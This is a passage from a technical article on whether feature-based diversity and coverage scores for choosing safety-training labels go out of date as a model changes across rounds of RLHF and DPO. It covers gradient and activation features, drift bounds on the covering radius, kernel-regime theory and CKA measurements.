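# When diversity measures based on a model's own features go out of date during repeated safety training

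## Diversity scores and repeated rounds of safety training

Safety training adjusts a language model so that it helps with legitimate requests and declines harmful ones. Much of it relies on people judging the model's own responses, which costs money. A team may have 200,000 candidate prompts but only enough budget to label a few thousand. One established way to choose among them is to aim for diversity. The team represents each candidate as a vector taken from inside the model, then picks candidates whose vectors are far apart, or picks them so that every other candidate in the pool is close to at least one pick. A diversity score measures how well a set of picks does this.

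Training usually happens in repeated rounds, and each round changes the model. Suppose a team can label 5,000 examples in round three. It computed its coverage scores, which measure how closely the labelled examples represent the pool, using the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model's parameters) from round one. It has trained the model since then, and computing new scores would mean running the whole pool through the current model. The team needs to know whether it can still trust the old scores.

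### What repeats in each round

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns comparisons between responses into a training signal. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A pretrained model first imitates demonstrations written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, because qualities such as harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer and people find it easier to choose the better of two. A reward model learns to predict these preferences, typically through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to increase the expected reward of its responses,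 minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to produce responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does the same job without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which one can rearrange to express the reward through the language model itself. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, give the formula:

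$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the loss for one labelled pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

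Ordinary gradient descent on this loss trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

Both methods can run once or many times. In Li and colleagues' iterative version, each round fits the reward to all the preferences collected so far, updates the language model, and samples new pairs of responses from the updated model. Human annotators then label these pairs, and the labels join the dataset for the next round. A team that is short of labels chooses which of the sampled responses to label before sending them to the annotators.

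The labelled set grows with each round and comes to include responses from several versions of the model. Part of the candidate pool is also new each round. A prompt may stay in the pool for a year, but a response the current model has just written has no stored vector from round one. To get one, the team would have to run the round-one checkpoint on that response.

### Activation features and gradient features

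A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds one vector per token, the hidden state. An activation feature condenses these into a single vector for the whole example, which takes two decisions: which layer to read, and how to pool across tokens. The final layer is a common choice. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) writes out the two usual pooling rules for hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_T$:

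$$\bar h_{\text{last}}=h_T,\qquad \bar h_{\text{mean}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t$$

The last token's state is a sensible summary because, in the models now in general use, each token's state draws on every token before it. The mean weights all tokens equally, and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that this dilutes signals active in only a few of them. This could matter for safety data, since one dangerous clause in a long, otherwise harmless prompt may hardly change the average.

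The best pooling rule differs between studies. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), which used hidden states to pick 10,000 training examples for a target task, a mean weighted by token position led to an average score of 46.4, against 45.8 for the plain mean and 45.4 for an end-of-sequence token alone. In *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), the last token did best for reward models fine-tuned on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. The main practical lesson for a team is to record which layer and pooling rule it uses in each round, because changing either will change its scores for reasons unrelated to training.

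A gradient feature describes how training on an example would change the model. It is computed from the gradient $\nabla_\theta\ell(x;\theta)$, which measures how the loss $\ell$ on an example $x$ changes with each of the model's parameters $\theta$. Two examples with nearly the same gradient would change the model in nearly the same way, so labeling the second probably adds little once the first is labeled.

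The full gradient has billions of entries. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, shrink it with two random projections. For the first, they attach low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product adds to a weight matrix $W$, so that the layer computes $Wz+BAz$ for an input $z$. They fill $A$ with random numbers and set $B$ to zero. This leaves the model's output unchanged, and the gradient with respect to $B$ equals $\nabla_W\ell\cdot A^{\top}$, a random projection of the full gradient. They then shorten the vector further with a second random projection. A diversity score depends only on distances between vectors, which random projections of this kind approximately preserve, with an error that falls as the number of retained dimensions rises.

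When Wang and colleagues first tried a method that looks for diverse gradients, it favoured examples with short responses or very large gradients. They then scaled every gradient to unit length. Preference data adds another complication because the DPO loss depends on which response the annotator prefers, which is unknown before labelling. Swapping the labels reverses the gradient's direction and changes its size. For an unlabelled pair, a team can therefore compute the line along which the pair would push the parameters, but not the direction along that line.

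Gradient features also take more compute. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, note that gradient features require a forward and a backward pass over the entire candidate pool, while activation features require only the forward pass. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so one activation vector for each of 200,000 candidates fits in under two gigabytes. Storing features is therefore a smaller problem than recomputing them, which is why reusing old ones is tempting.

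### Four diversity scores

Let $\phi_\theta(x)$ be the feature of example $x$ under parameters $\theta$, $P$ the candidate pool, and $S$ the labelled set, including any examples the team is about to add. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the features of examples $i$ and $j$, and $s_{ij}$ their similarity.

The covering radius is the distance from the worst-served candidate to its nearest labelled example:

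$$\delta(S)=\max_{i\in P}\ \min_{j\in S} d_{ij}$$

Minimising this radius with a fixed number of labels is the k-centre problem. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) applied it to choosing which images to label for neural networks. Solving the problem exactly is intractable in general, but a greedy method gives a radius at most twice the best possible. The method repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from its nearest labelled example until the budget runs out. In the paper, with 10,000 images already labelled and 5,000 to choose, the greedy step took two seconds, after 104 seconds to compute the distance matrix.

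A single odd candidate can fix the value of the radius. Facility location is gentler, because it adds up over the pool instead of taking the worst case:

$$F(S)=\sum_{i\in P}\ \max_{j\in S} s_{ij}$$

*Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains facility location in terms of clients and facilities. Each candidate is a client, its most similar labelled example is the facility that serves it, and the score is the total quality of service. If 999 candidates sit close to a labelled example and one sits far away, the radius depends on the distant one, while the facility location score depends mostly on the other 999. It is not obvious which measure a safety team wants, because the distant candidate may be garbled text or a kind of attack that nobody has yet labelled.

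If no similarities are negative, greedy selection reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best attainable facility-location score. However, Yao and colleagues found that when nearly every pair has some similarity, the first few picks capture most of the score and later picks become hard to tell apart, so they keep only the largest similarities for each candidate. A chosen example also represents itself perfectly, and according to *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), this draws facility location over gradients towards the noisiest examples.

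The log-determinant works from the matrix $K_S$ of similarities among the labelled examples alone:

$$\log\det(K_S)$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the solid that the feature vectors span, so it is large when the vectors point in different directions and zero when two of them coincide. With cosine similarity, the determinant is also zero whenever the set holds more examples than the features have dimensions. The team with 5,000 labels and 4,096-dimensional activations would therefore get a score of minus infinity. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a tiny constant to the diagonal of the matrix. *NADS* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses $\log\det(I+K_S)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The score also depends on the number of examples, so the difference between a team's score for 5,000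 labelled examples in round one and its score for 15,000 in round three does not by itself show a gain in diversity.

The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), expresses diversity as an effective number of distinct examples:

$$\text{VS}(S)=\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_S/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples and each example has similarity 1 with itself. They sum to one, so we can treat them as proportions and take their entropy. The score runs from 1, when all the examples are identical, to $n$, when every pair has similarity 0. Two examples with cosine similarity 0.9 score about 1.2, compared with 2 if their similarity were 0.

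The log-determinant and the Vendi score are computed without comparing the labelled set to the pool, so a widely spread labelled set can score well on both even when a whole region of the pool has no labelled example nearby. Covering radius and facility location are the coverage scores in the strict sense because they compare the labelled set with the pool.

### Two questions about an old score

These formulas use prompts and responses only through $\phi_\theta$, which is computed with the parameters $\theta$ of one checkpoint. Wang and colleagues say that their log-determinant measure "depends entirely on the kernel", the function that supplies the similarities. The same is true of the other three scores if distance counts as a kind of kernel. The same 5,000 examples can therefore have different covering radii under the round-one and round-three models.

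Su and colleagues show that the choice of feature map can strongly affect how well a diversity measure works. They built text collections with a known order of diversity and tested whether 21 measures recovered that order, first with one sentence encoder and then with others. Most of their findings held across encoders, but the performance of individual measures varied. With one encoder, average pairwise distance was weak at detecting both how many topics a collection covers and how evenly it covers them. With a second it was reasonable at both, and with a third it was good only at detecting evenness. An encoder of writing style could not recover diversity of meaning at all. These encoders were trained separately, and two checkpoints of one model should usually be much more alike. The result is therefore a reason to measure the shift between training rounds, but it doesn't show how large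 that shift is.

The team's problem in round three divides into two questions, which need different evidence.

1. Does the old score still agree with the new one? This concerns two checkpoints and the same examples, and a team can settle it by recomputing. Agreement in rank matters more than agreement in value. If training doubled every distance, the covering radius would double too, but greedy selection would pick exactly the same examples.
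2. Does either score show what the model has not yet learned? Fresh features do not settle this. A coverage score records where the labelled examples lie, and a model can train on an example and still handle it badly.

The second question is easy to overlook because the best-known argument for coverage assumes an answer to it. Sener and Savarese proved, for image classifiers, that the gap between the average loss on the labelled examples and the average loss on the whole dataset is at most a constant times the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Their theorem requires zero loss on every labelled example, which they call not entirely realistic even for images. This assumption is harder to defend for human preferences, because annotators disagree and no model can satisfy all of them. Sener and Savarese also trained a new network from scratch after each round and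 measured distances in its final layer, so their experiments did not test features from an earlier model.

Nayak and colleagues tested more directly whether distance in a feature space tracks learning, though they used supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, not safety feedback. They ranked a pool of instruction data by similarity to a small set of examples from a target task, split the ranking into ten bands, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. With gradient features, nearer bands reliably gave lower loss on the target examples. With hidden states or an outside sentence encoder, the relation was weak or inconsistent, and the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss. Even with gradient features, lower loss did not always mean better task performance. In the nearest band, examples selected with the sentence encoder led to better results than those selected with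 gradients on four of five tasks.

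## Why a coverage score goes out of date

Between round one and round three, training can move the features, so the same text now has a different vector. The model can also write different responses, so part of the pool is new text. And it may have failed to learn from a labelled example, or learned from it and later forgotten. Re-embedding the same text with the current model corrects for the moved features, but not for new responses, failed learning or forgetting.

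### Features, responses and learning can change separately

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes a training method whose first stage changes a model's responses but not its features. This stage trains only the classifier, the final matrix that turns hidden states into a score for each possible next token, and freezes every other parameter. A fixed piece of text therefore keeps exactly the same hidden states, and a stored activation feature stays correct. The model's output probabilities still change, and so do the responses it writes.

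Reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses less varied. Tomihari's explanation is that the hidden states of different examples already point in similar directions (average cosine similarity is 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B), so when training rewards a token in one context, part of the update raises that token's probability in other contexts. Sampled tokens tend to be ones the model already gave a high probability, so training makes its usual outputs even more likely. A pool of round-one responses may then contain many that the round-three model would almost never produce. Re-embedding the pool gives accurate vectors, but the text no longer represents the model's behaviour.

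How quickly a coverage score goes out of date depends partly on the training method. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO, unlike supervised fine-tuning or DPO, trains on new responses in every iteration.

Even with a fixed dataset, stored responses can become a worse guide to what the model writes. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO. They measured how often the model gave the preferred response in a stored pair a higher probability than the rejected one, and how often an automatic judge preferred the model's new responses to a baseline. Both rates rose early in training. Once the parameters had moved far enough from their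 starting point, the model kept getting better at ranking stored pairs, but the judge preferred its new responses less often.

The same work shows that training on a labelled pair often fails to correct the model. In Chen and colleagues' run of Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, training had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially misranked training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. The model had also started to misrank some pairs that it used to get right. A coverage score still counts all these pairs as perfectly covered, because each is its own nearest labelled example.

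The DPO loss can fall a long way without changing which response the model gives the higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response $e^c$ times the probability of the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=20$, the loss must fall from about 0.69 at the start of training to about 0.13 before the ranking changes. Ranking is a demanding test, and it penalises long responses, which tend to have lower probability however good they are. Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of overall quality, but it is a direct check on whether the model learned a particular label.

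Models can also forget. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the answer replaces human feedback. When they extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems that had been out of its reach but gradually lost accuracy on easier ones. Safety behaviour may fade at a different rate, or not at all. If it does fade, the examples that taught it in round one still count as covered in round three.

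### How far the radius can change

Movements in the feature map matter here only if they change the distances between features. Rotating or reflecting all the features together, or shifting them all by the same amount, leaves those distances unchanged. A team should therefore remove any shared rotation and shift before it measures how far the features have moved.

Let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_3$ be the feature maps in rounds one and three. Choose the rotation $Q$ and shift $b$ that bring the two sets of features as close together as possible, and let $e$ be the largest movement that remains:

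$$\|\phi_3(x)-(Q\phi_1(x)+b)\|\le e\quad\text{for every candidate and labelled example } x$$

Each example has moved by at most $e$, so by the triangle inequality the distance between any two examples has changed by at most $2e$.

Let $m_1(i)$ be the distance from candidate $i$ to its nearest labelled example in round one. In round three that same labelled example is at most $m_1(i)+2e$ away. Another labelled example may now be closer, which can only reduce the distance, so $m_3(i)\le m_1(i)+2e$. The same argument with the rounds swapped gives $m_1(i)\le m_3(i)+2e$. The covering radius is the largest of these nearest distances, and if none of them changes by more than $2e$, their maximum cannot either:

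$$|\delta_3(S)-\delta_1(S)|\le 2e$$

No smaller bound works in general. If a candidate is at 0 on a line and the only labelled example is at 1, moving each point away from the other by $e$ increases the radius from 1 to $1+2e$.

Whether $2e$ is small depends on the radius. If $e=0.5$ and the old radius was 10, the current radius is between 9 and 11, which is probably good enough. If the old radius was 1, the current radius could be anything from 0 to 2.

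Small movements in each round can also add up to a large one. Suppose the largest movement after alignment is $e_1$ between rounds one and two, and $e_2$ between rounds two and three. The largest movement from round one to round three is then at most $e_1+e_2$, so a round-one radius could be wrong by as much as $2(e_1+e_2)$ in round three.

A nearly correct radius also doesn't guarantee the same selections. Greedy k-centre selection picks the candidate farthest from its nearest selected example. Two candidates' nearest distances can each change by up to $2e$ in opposite directions, so their order is certain to survive only if the gap between those distances was more than $4e$. In a pool of 200,000 candidates, many gaps will be smaller than that. A team that cares only about selection can remove any common change of scale before measuring $e$, since rescaling every distance equally doesn't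 affect the greedy picks.

Because $e$ is a maximum, one example that moves far can make the bound useless. The average nearest distance is less sensitive: it changes by at most the average movement of the candidates plus the largest movement of any labelled example, so a few candidates that move far have little effect on it. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (2026) tested k-centre selection on simulated data and images, and found that a smaller radius did not consistently come with a smaller gap between the loss on the labelled sample and the loss on the pool. On the images, selecting for average distance gave better accuracy than random sampling. Nobody has shown that these results carry over to preference data, but they are some reason to track the average as well as the radius, even when the features are recent.

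### A small example

Suppose the pool contains four examples, A to D, and the team has labelled A and C. Training moves the features as follows.

| Example | First checkpoint | Distance to nearest label | Second checkpoint | Distance to nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (labelled) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 4) | 4 |
| C (labelled) | (6, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| D | (7, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

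At the first checkpoint, the examples form two tight pairs, A with B and C with D. The team has labelled one example from each pair, and the radius is 1. At the second checkpoint, A, C and D are close together, B is on its own, and the radius is 4. Training has separated A and B, which the model used to represent almost identically. This could happen when safety training teaches a model to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with similar wording.

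If the team can label one more example, B and D are both at distance 1 in the stale features, so the team has no reason to prefer B. But labelling B would reduce the current radius from 4 to 1, while labelling D would reduce it only to about 3.2, the distance from B to D. The labelled set has not changed, and the old score was correct when the team computed it.

The $2e$ bound holds here, but it is too loose to help. The distance between A and D fell from 7 to about 1.4. Rotations and shifts don't change distances, so even after alignment, at least one of the two must be 2.8 or more from its old position. The bound therefore allows the radius to change by at least 5.6, but the actual change was 3.

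### Mixing vectors from different checkpoints

So far each score has used features from a single checkpoint. Mixing features from different checkpoints is a worse error, and it is easy to make by accident. For example, a team may have stored vectors for its labelled set from an earlier checkpoint. When the current model writes new responses, the obvious step is to embed them with the current model and measure their distances to the stored vectors.

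Suppose one of the new responses is an exact duplicate of C. The current model places it at (1, 0), but the stored vector for C is still at (6, 0), so the duplicate appears to be 5 away from C and 1 away from the stored A. If both vectors came from the same checkpoint, old or new, the distance between the duplicate and C would be zero. Mixing checkpoints therefore matches the response to the wrong labelled example and counts a duplicate as new.

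Mixing old and new features also causes errors when the movement would otherwise be harmless. Suppose training had only rotated every feature by 90 degrees about the origin. The old features alone would give the correct radius, as would the new features alone. But C would have moved from (6, 0) to (0, 6), so a fresh copy of C would appear to be about 8.5 away from its own stored vector. Before comparing two vectors, a team must compute both with the same checkpoint or align the two sets of features.

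### What gradients register about learning

An example can keep the same activation feature whether or not the model has learned the right response to it. Gradient features are different, because they also depend on the model's error. The last layer makes this easy to see. For the usual next-token loss, let $h$ be the activation entering the final matrix $W$, let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities, and let $t$ be the target, with a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else. Then

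$$\nabla_W\ell=(p-t)\,h^\top$$

The length of this gradient is the length of the error $p-t$ times the length of the activation $h$. If the activation has length 2 and training reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradient shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1. A fresh gradient therefore reflects the model's improvement on the example even if the activation hasn't moved, while a stale gradient still has length 1.0.

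*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019) introduced BADGE, a method that uses this to choose examples to label. BADGE computes a last-layer gradient for each unlabelled example and samples examples whose gradients are far apart. Examples on which the model is confident have short gradients, so they are close together near the origin and BADGE rarely picks more than a few of them. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) writes out the same product of error and activation to explain how BADGE combines uncertainty with diversity.

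However, gradients only partly reflect what a model has learned. An unlabelled example has no target, so BADGE computes the gradient using the model's most likely answer as the label. If the model is confident but wrong, the gradient is small even though the true label would produce a large one. This could be a serious gap in safety training, because a model that confidently classifies a harmful request as harmless would look as if it had nothing to learn from that request.

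With DPO the error takes a different form. Write $m$ for the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response. The gradient for a labelled pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

Here $\sigma(-m)$ acts as the error, starting at 0.5 and falling as $m$ rises. In the earlier case with $\beta=0.1$ and $c=20$, the error has already fallen to 0.18 when the loss reaches 0.2. Judging by the gradient, the model would seem to have learned most of the lesson, but it still assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Conversely, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that in models that handle both images and text, the part of the DPO gradient from an easily rejected response can stay large when the loss is already small.

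Scaling each gradient to unit length removes the information carried by its length. According to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of labelling for hate speech detection, the length of a BADGE gradient "captures uncertainty" and its direction "captures the type of update". Two gradients of length 1.0 and 0.1 that point the same way become identical after scaling. Scaling is still useful because raw gradients can favour short responses and extreme examples. One simple compromise is to use the unit vector for diversity and store the original length alongside it.

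### The kernel regime

There is a body of theory that predicts little movement in the features during fine-tuning. It begins by splitting the gradient of the loss into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial f}\,\nabla_\theta f$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $\partial\ell/\partial f$ is the error, and $\nabla_\theta f$ describes how the output depends on the parameters. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) say that training shows kernel behaviour if the output changes almost linearly with the parameters and $\nabla_\theta f$ stays almost the same as before training. Researchers also call this the lazy regime.

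The kernel in the name is the similarity between two examples' output gradients:

$$K(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x),\nabla_\theta f(x')\rangle$$

The kernel determines how training on one example affects another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this idea in its study of models that refuse harmless requests. To a first approximation, one training step on $x$ changes the output on $x'$ in proportion to the kernel between them multiplied by the error on $x$. If the kernel assigns high similarity to a question about killing a person and one about killing a computer process, training the model to refuse the first will push it towards refusing the second.

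If $\nabla_\theta f$ stays exactly fixed, so do the final-layer activations, because the gradient of the output with respect to the final matrix is the activation itself. Loss gradients still change, since the error shrinks as the model learns. In DPO, where $m$ can be treated as the output, $\nabla_\theta m$ would stay fixed while $\sigma(-m)$ fell. A gradient scaled to unit length would then stay correct throughout training, but only because scaling removes $\sigma(-m)$, the only part of the gradient that learning changes.

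The original theory covered infinitely wide networks with random starting parameters. Malladi and colleagues extended it to pretrained models. They argue that if a prompt makes a new task resemble the model's original training, the model already does fairly well and needs only a small adjustment. They tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, using 16 or 64 examples per class, and 8 tasks consistently produced kernel behaviour. Tasks with awkward prompts often did not, including one whose prompt was just a colon.

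However, they counted features as fixed if the average relative difference between the kernels before and after training was no more than 2, so a typical entry could change by twice its original size. That threshold may be reasonable for explaining how training works, but it is far too loose to justify reusing a coverage score.

Later tests use larger models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computed the kernel matrix before training and after each of ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks. The cosine similarity between the old and new matrices was almost always above 0.98, both with low-rank adapters and with full fine-tuning. In one set of runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it stayed above 0.99 for 50 epochs.

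A cosine of 0.98 still leaves a difference equal to about 20 percent of the matrix's overall size. The cosine can also be this high when many examples have changed neighbours. Suppose 100 examples form two equal groups, with similarity 0.9 within each group and 0.8 between groups. If training formed two new groups, each with half its members from each old group, the cosine between the two matrices would still be about 0.997. It would stay high because it mostly reflects the similarity that all the examples share, whereas coverage depends on the differences. Nothing suggests that Wang, Liu and colleagues saw a reshuffle like this, but their measure could not have ruled it out. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) found that reusing loss gradients from checkpoint 40 at checkpoint 120 recovered only 57 to 77 percent of the examples that would have been chosen using fresh features.

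Nguyen and colleagues approximated each trained model by a linear extrapolation from its starting parameters, then measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the model and its approximation. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained with supervised fine-tuning. In a separate comparison with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the kernel hardly changed under reinforcement learning and changed much more under supervised fine-tuning.

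This seems to conflict with the stable kernels that Wang, Liu and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning. The amount of training may explain part of the difference, because they adapted models to narrow tasks, while the supervised models in the other comparison had become general reasoning models. The measures also differ, since a cosine ignores changes in overall scale. Neither result comes from RLHF or DPO. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the linear approximation began to break down when they prolonged training, so it may not hold over many rounds.

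Nguyen and colleagues also report small changes in activations under reinforcement learning, but their two measures cannot establish whether a coverage score is still accurate. One is the angle between the main directions of the old and new activations, which grows if the activations rotate, even though rotation changes no distances. The other compares how much the activations spread along those directions. If two examples swapped vectors, both measures would be zero, yet each example would have new neighbours.

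Recent papers specify more carefully when the kernel regime applies. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable for sufficiently wide networks, including those with pretrained transformer decoders. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) observe that real fine-tuning does not always behave this way, and add a penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting values. Without the penalty, their bound on how far the parameters can move grows in proportion to training time. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the distance never exceeds a constant proportional to $1/\lambda$, though too strong a penalty can hurt performance on the new task.

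Safety training usually has a penalty too, but it applies to the model's output probabilities, not directly to its parameters or hidden states. Many teams also replace the reference model between rounds. The penalty in round three then keeps the model close to the round-two model, but no penalty keeps it close to the round-one checkpoint that produced the stored features. Even if each round stays within the kernel regime, the features could move a long way over several rounds.

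## How far activation features move during fine-tuning

A stored coverage score stays useful after training if each candidate keeps roughly the same nearest neighbours, clusters keep the same members, and the selection method still picks the same examples. Few studies measure any of these directly. Most report a single similarity figure for a whole set of examples, usually after supervised fine-tuning. That figure can stay high while coverage of a small but important group gets much worse.

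### Centred kernel alignment

The usual figure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two checkpoints arrange the same $n$ examples. Let row $i$ of $X$ be the activation feature of example $i$ at the old checkpoint, and row $i$ of $Y$ its feature at the new one. The matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ then hold the inner product of every pair. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the formula:

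$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K,\bar L\rangle_F}{\|\bar K\|_F\,\|\bar L\|_F},\qquad \bar K=HKH,\quad \bar L=HLH$$

Here $H=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ subtracts the mean, and the numerator is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices. CKA is 1 when the two checkpoints arrange the examples identically and close to 0 when the two arrangements are unrelated.

Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling all the features at one checkpoint leaves CKA unchanged. This makes CKA suitable for measuring coverage, because these changes don't affect greedy k-centre selection either. CKA also subtracts the mean, which removes the similarity that all the examples share. In the earlier example, where two groups of 50 exchanged half their members, CKA would fall below 0.1, whereas the plain cosine between the similarity matrices stayed at 0.997.

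CKA sums over all pairs of requests, and a group that makes up 1 percent of the pool appears in only about 2 percent of them. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 requests in two tight clusters, 505 at (1, 0) and 495 at (−1, 0). Ten of the 505 are harmful requests that the old checkpoint represents exactly like harmless ones. Training moves those ten to (1, 2) and leaves the rest in place. If the team has labelled only harmless requests, including some from each cluster, the covering radius rises from 0 to 2, the distance between the two original clusters, while CKA between the old and new features is 0.999.

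Neighbour overlap is closer to what coverage depends on. Let $N_k(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of example $i$. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that survive training:

$$O_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{old}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{new}}(i)|}{k}$$

This average can also hide the ten harmful requests because they are such a small part of the pool. A team worried about a rare group should calculate that group's overlap separately.

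A third option is to compare each example's old vector with its new one, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) does using cosine similarity. This identifies the examples that moved most. However, if the whole pool rotates together, every cosine also falls, even though each example keeps the same neighbours.

### Later layers move most

Supervised fine-tuning mostly changes the last layers, which teams commonly use for features. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the similarity between a base model and its fine-tuned version dropped sharply from layer 56 onwards, reaching about 0.94 at the final layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports larger changes, with token-level CKA of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 over the last tenth of the network. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B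 further on augmented text and found a final-layer CKA of 0.76 to 0.82 for one set of conditions. None of these experiments used human feedback on safety.

Changes in dimension follow a similar pattern. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) measured intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions a layer's representations use. Fine-tuning barely changed it in the lower half of the network but raised it sharply in layers past about 60 percent of the network's depth.

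A team could therefore keep its features up to date for longer by taking them from a middle layer. But a layer that changes little may also barely represent the distinctions that safety training is meant to teach.

Summary statistics computed separately for each checkpoint are a poor substitute for comparing the checkpoints directly. The layer-wise analysis also measured effective rank, which is another measure of how many directions a model uses. The effective ranks of the base and fine-tuned models rose and fell together across layers, even though the direct comparison showed the deep layers diverging.

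### Reinforcement learning moves features less than supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, using models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. They embedded random Wikipedia paragraphs with each trained model and with the original, then compared the embeddings using CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to pairs that are near neighbours at both checkpoints. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the kernel changed less under reinforcement learning.

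In the CKNNA formula that Shenfeld and colleagues print, the same restriction applies to the numerator and the normalising terms. A pair that stops being neighbours therefore drops out of the calculation, so a score of 0.94 describes only the pairs that remain and doesn't mean that 94 percent of pairs stayed neighbours.

Some of the gap between the methods may come from the training data. The language tasks were mathematics, science questions and tool use. For mathematics and science, the supervised models imitated responses written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, while the reinforcement learning models trained on their own responses and were rewarded for success. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained a supervised model on data generated by a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, it learned the new task and forgot old ones at about the same rate as with reinforcement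 learning. They measured forgetting rather than features in that test, but the result suggests that training on text unfamiliar to the model, which includes demonstrations written by people, is part of what moves it.

The feature comparison did not include DPO. In a separate test, Shenfeld and colleagues found that methods that train on the model's current responses changed its output probabilities less than methods that train on stored ones. DPO on a fixed set of pairs trains on stored responses, so it might move features more than reinforcement learning does, but this is an inference from output probabilities. Their reinforcement learning also used no KL penalty, whereas RLHF usually uses one, which could reduce the movement further.

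The Wikipedia paragraphs have little to do with the training tasks, so they show how far training disturbed the model's general representations. Activations on safety prompts could move further during safety training, because those prompts resemble the training data.

### Measurements from safety training

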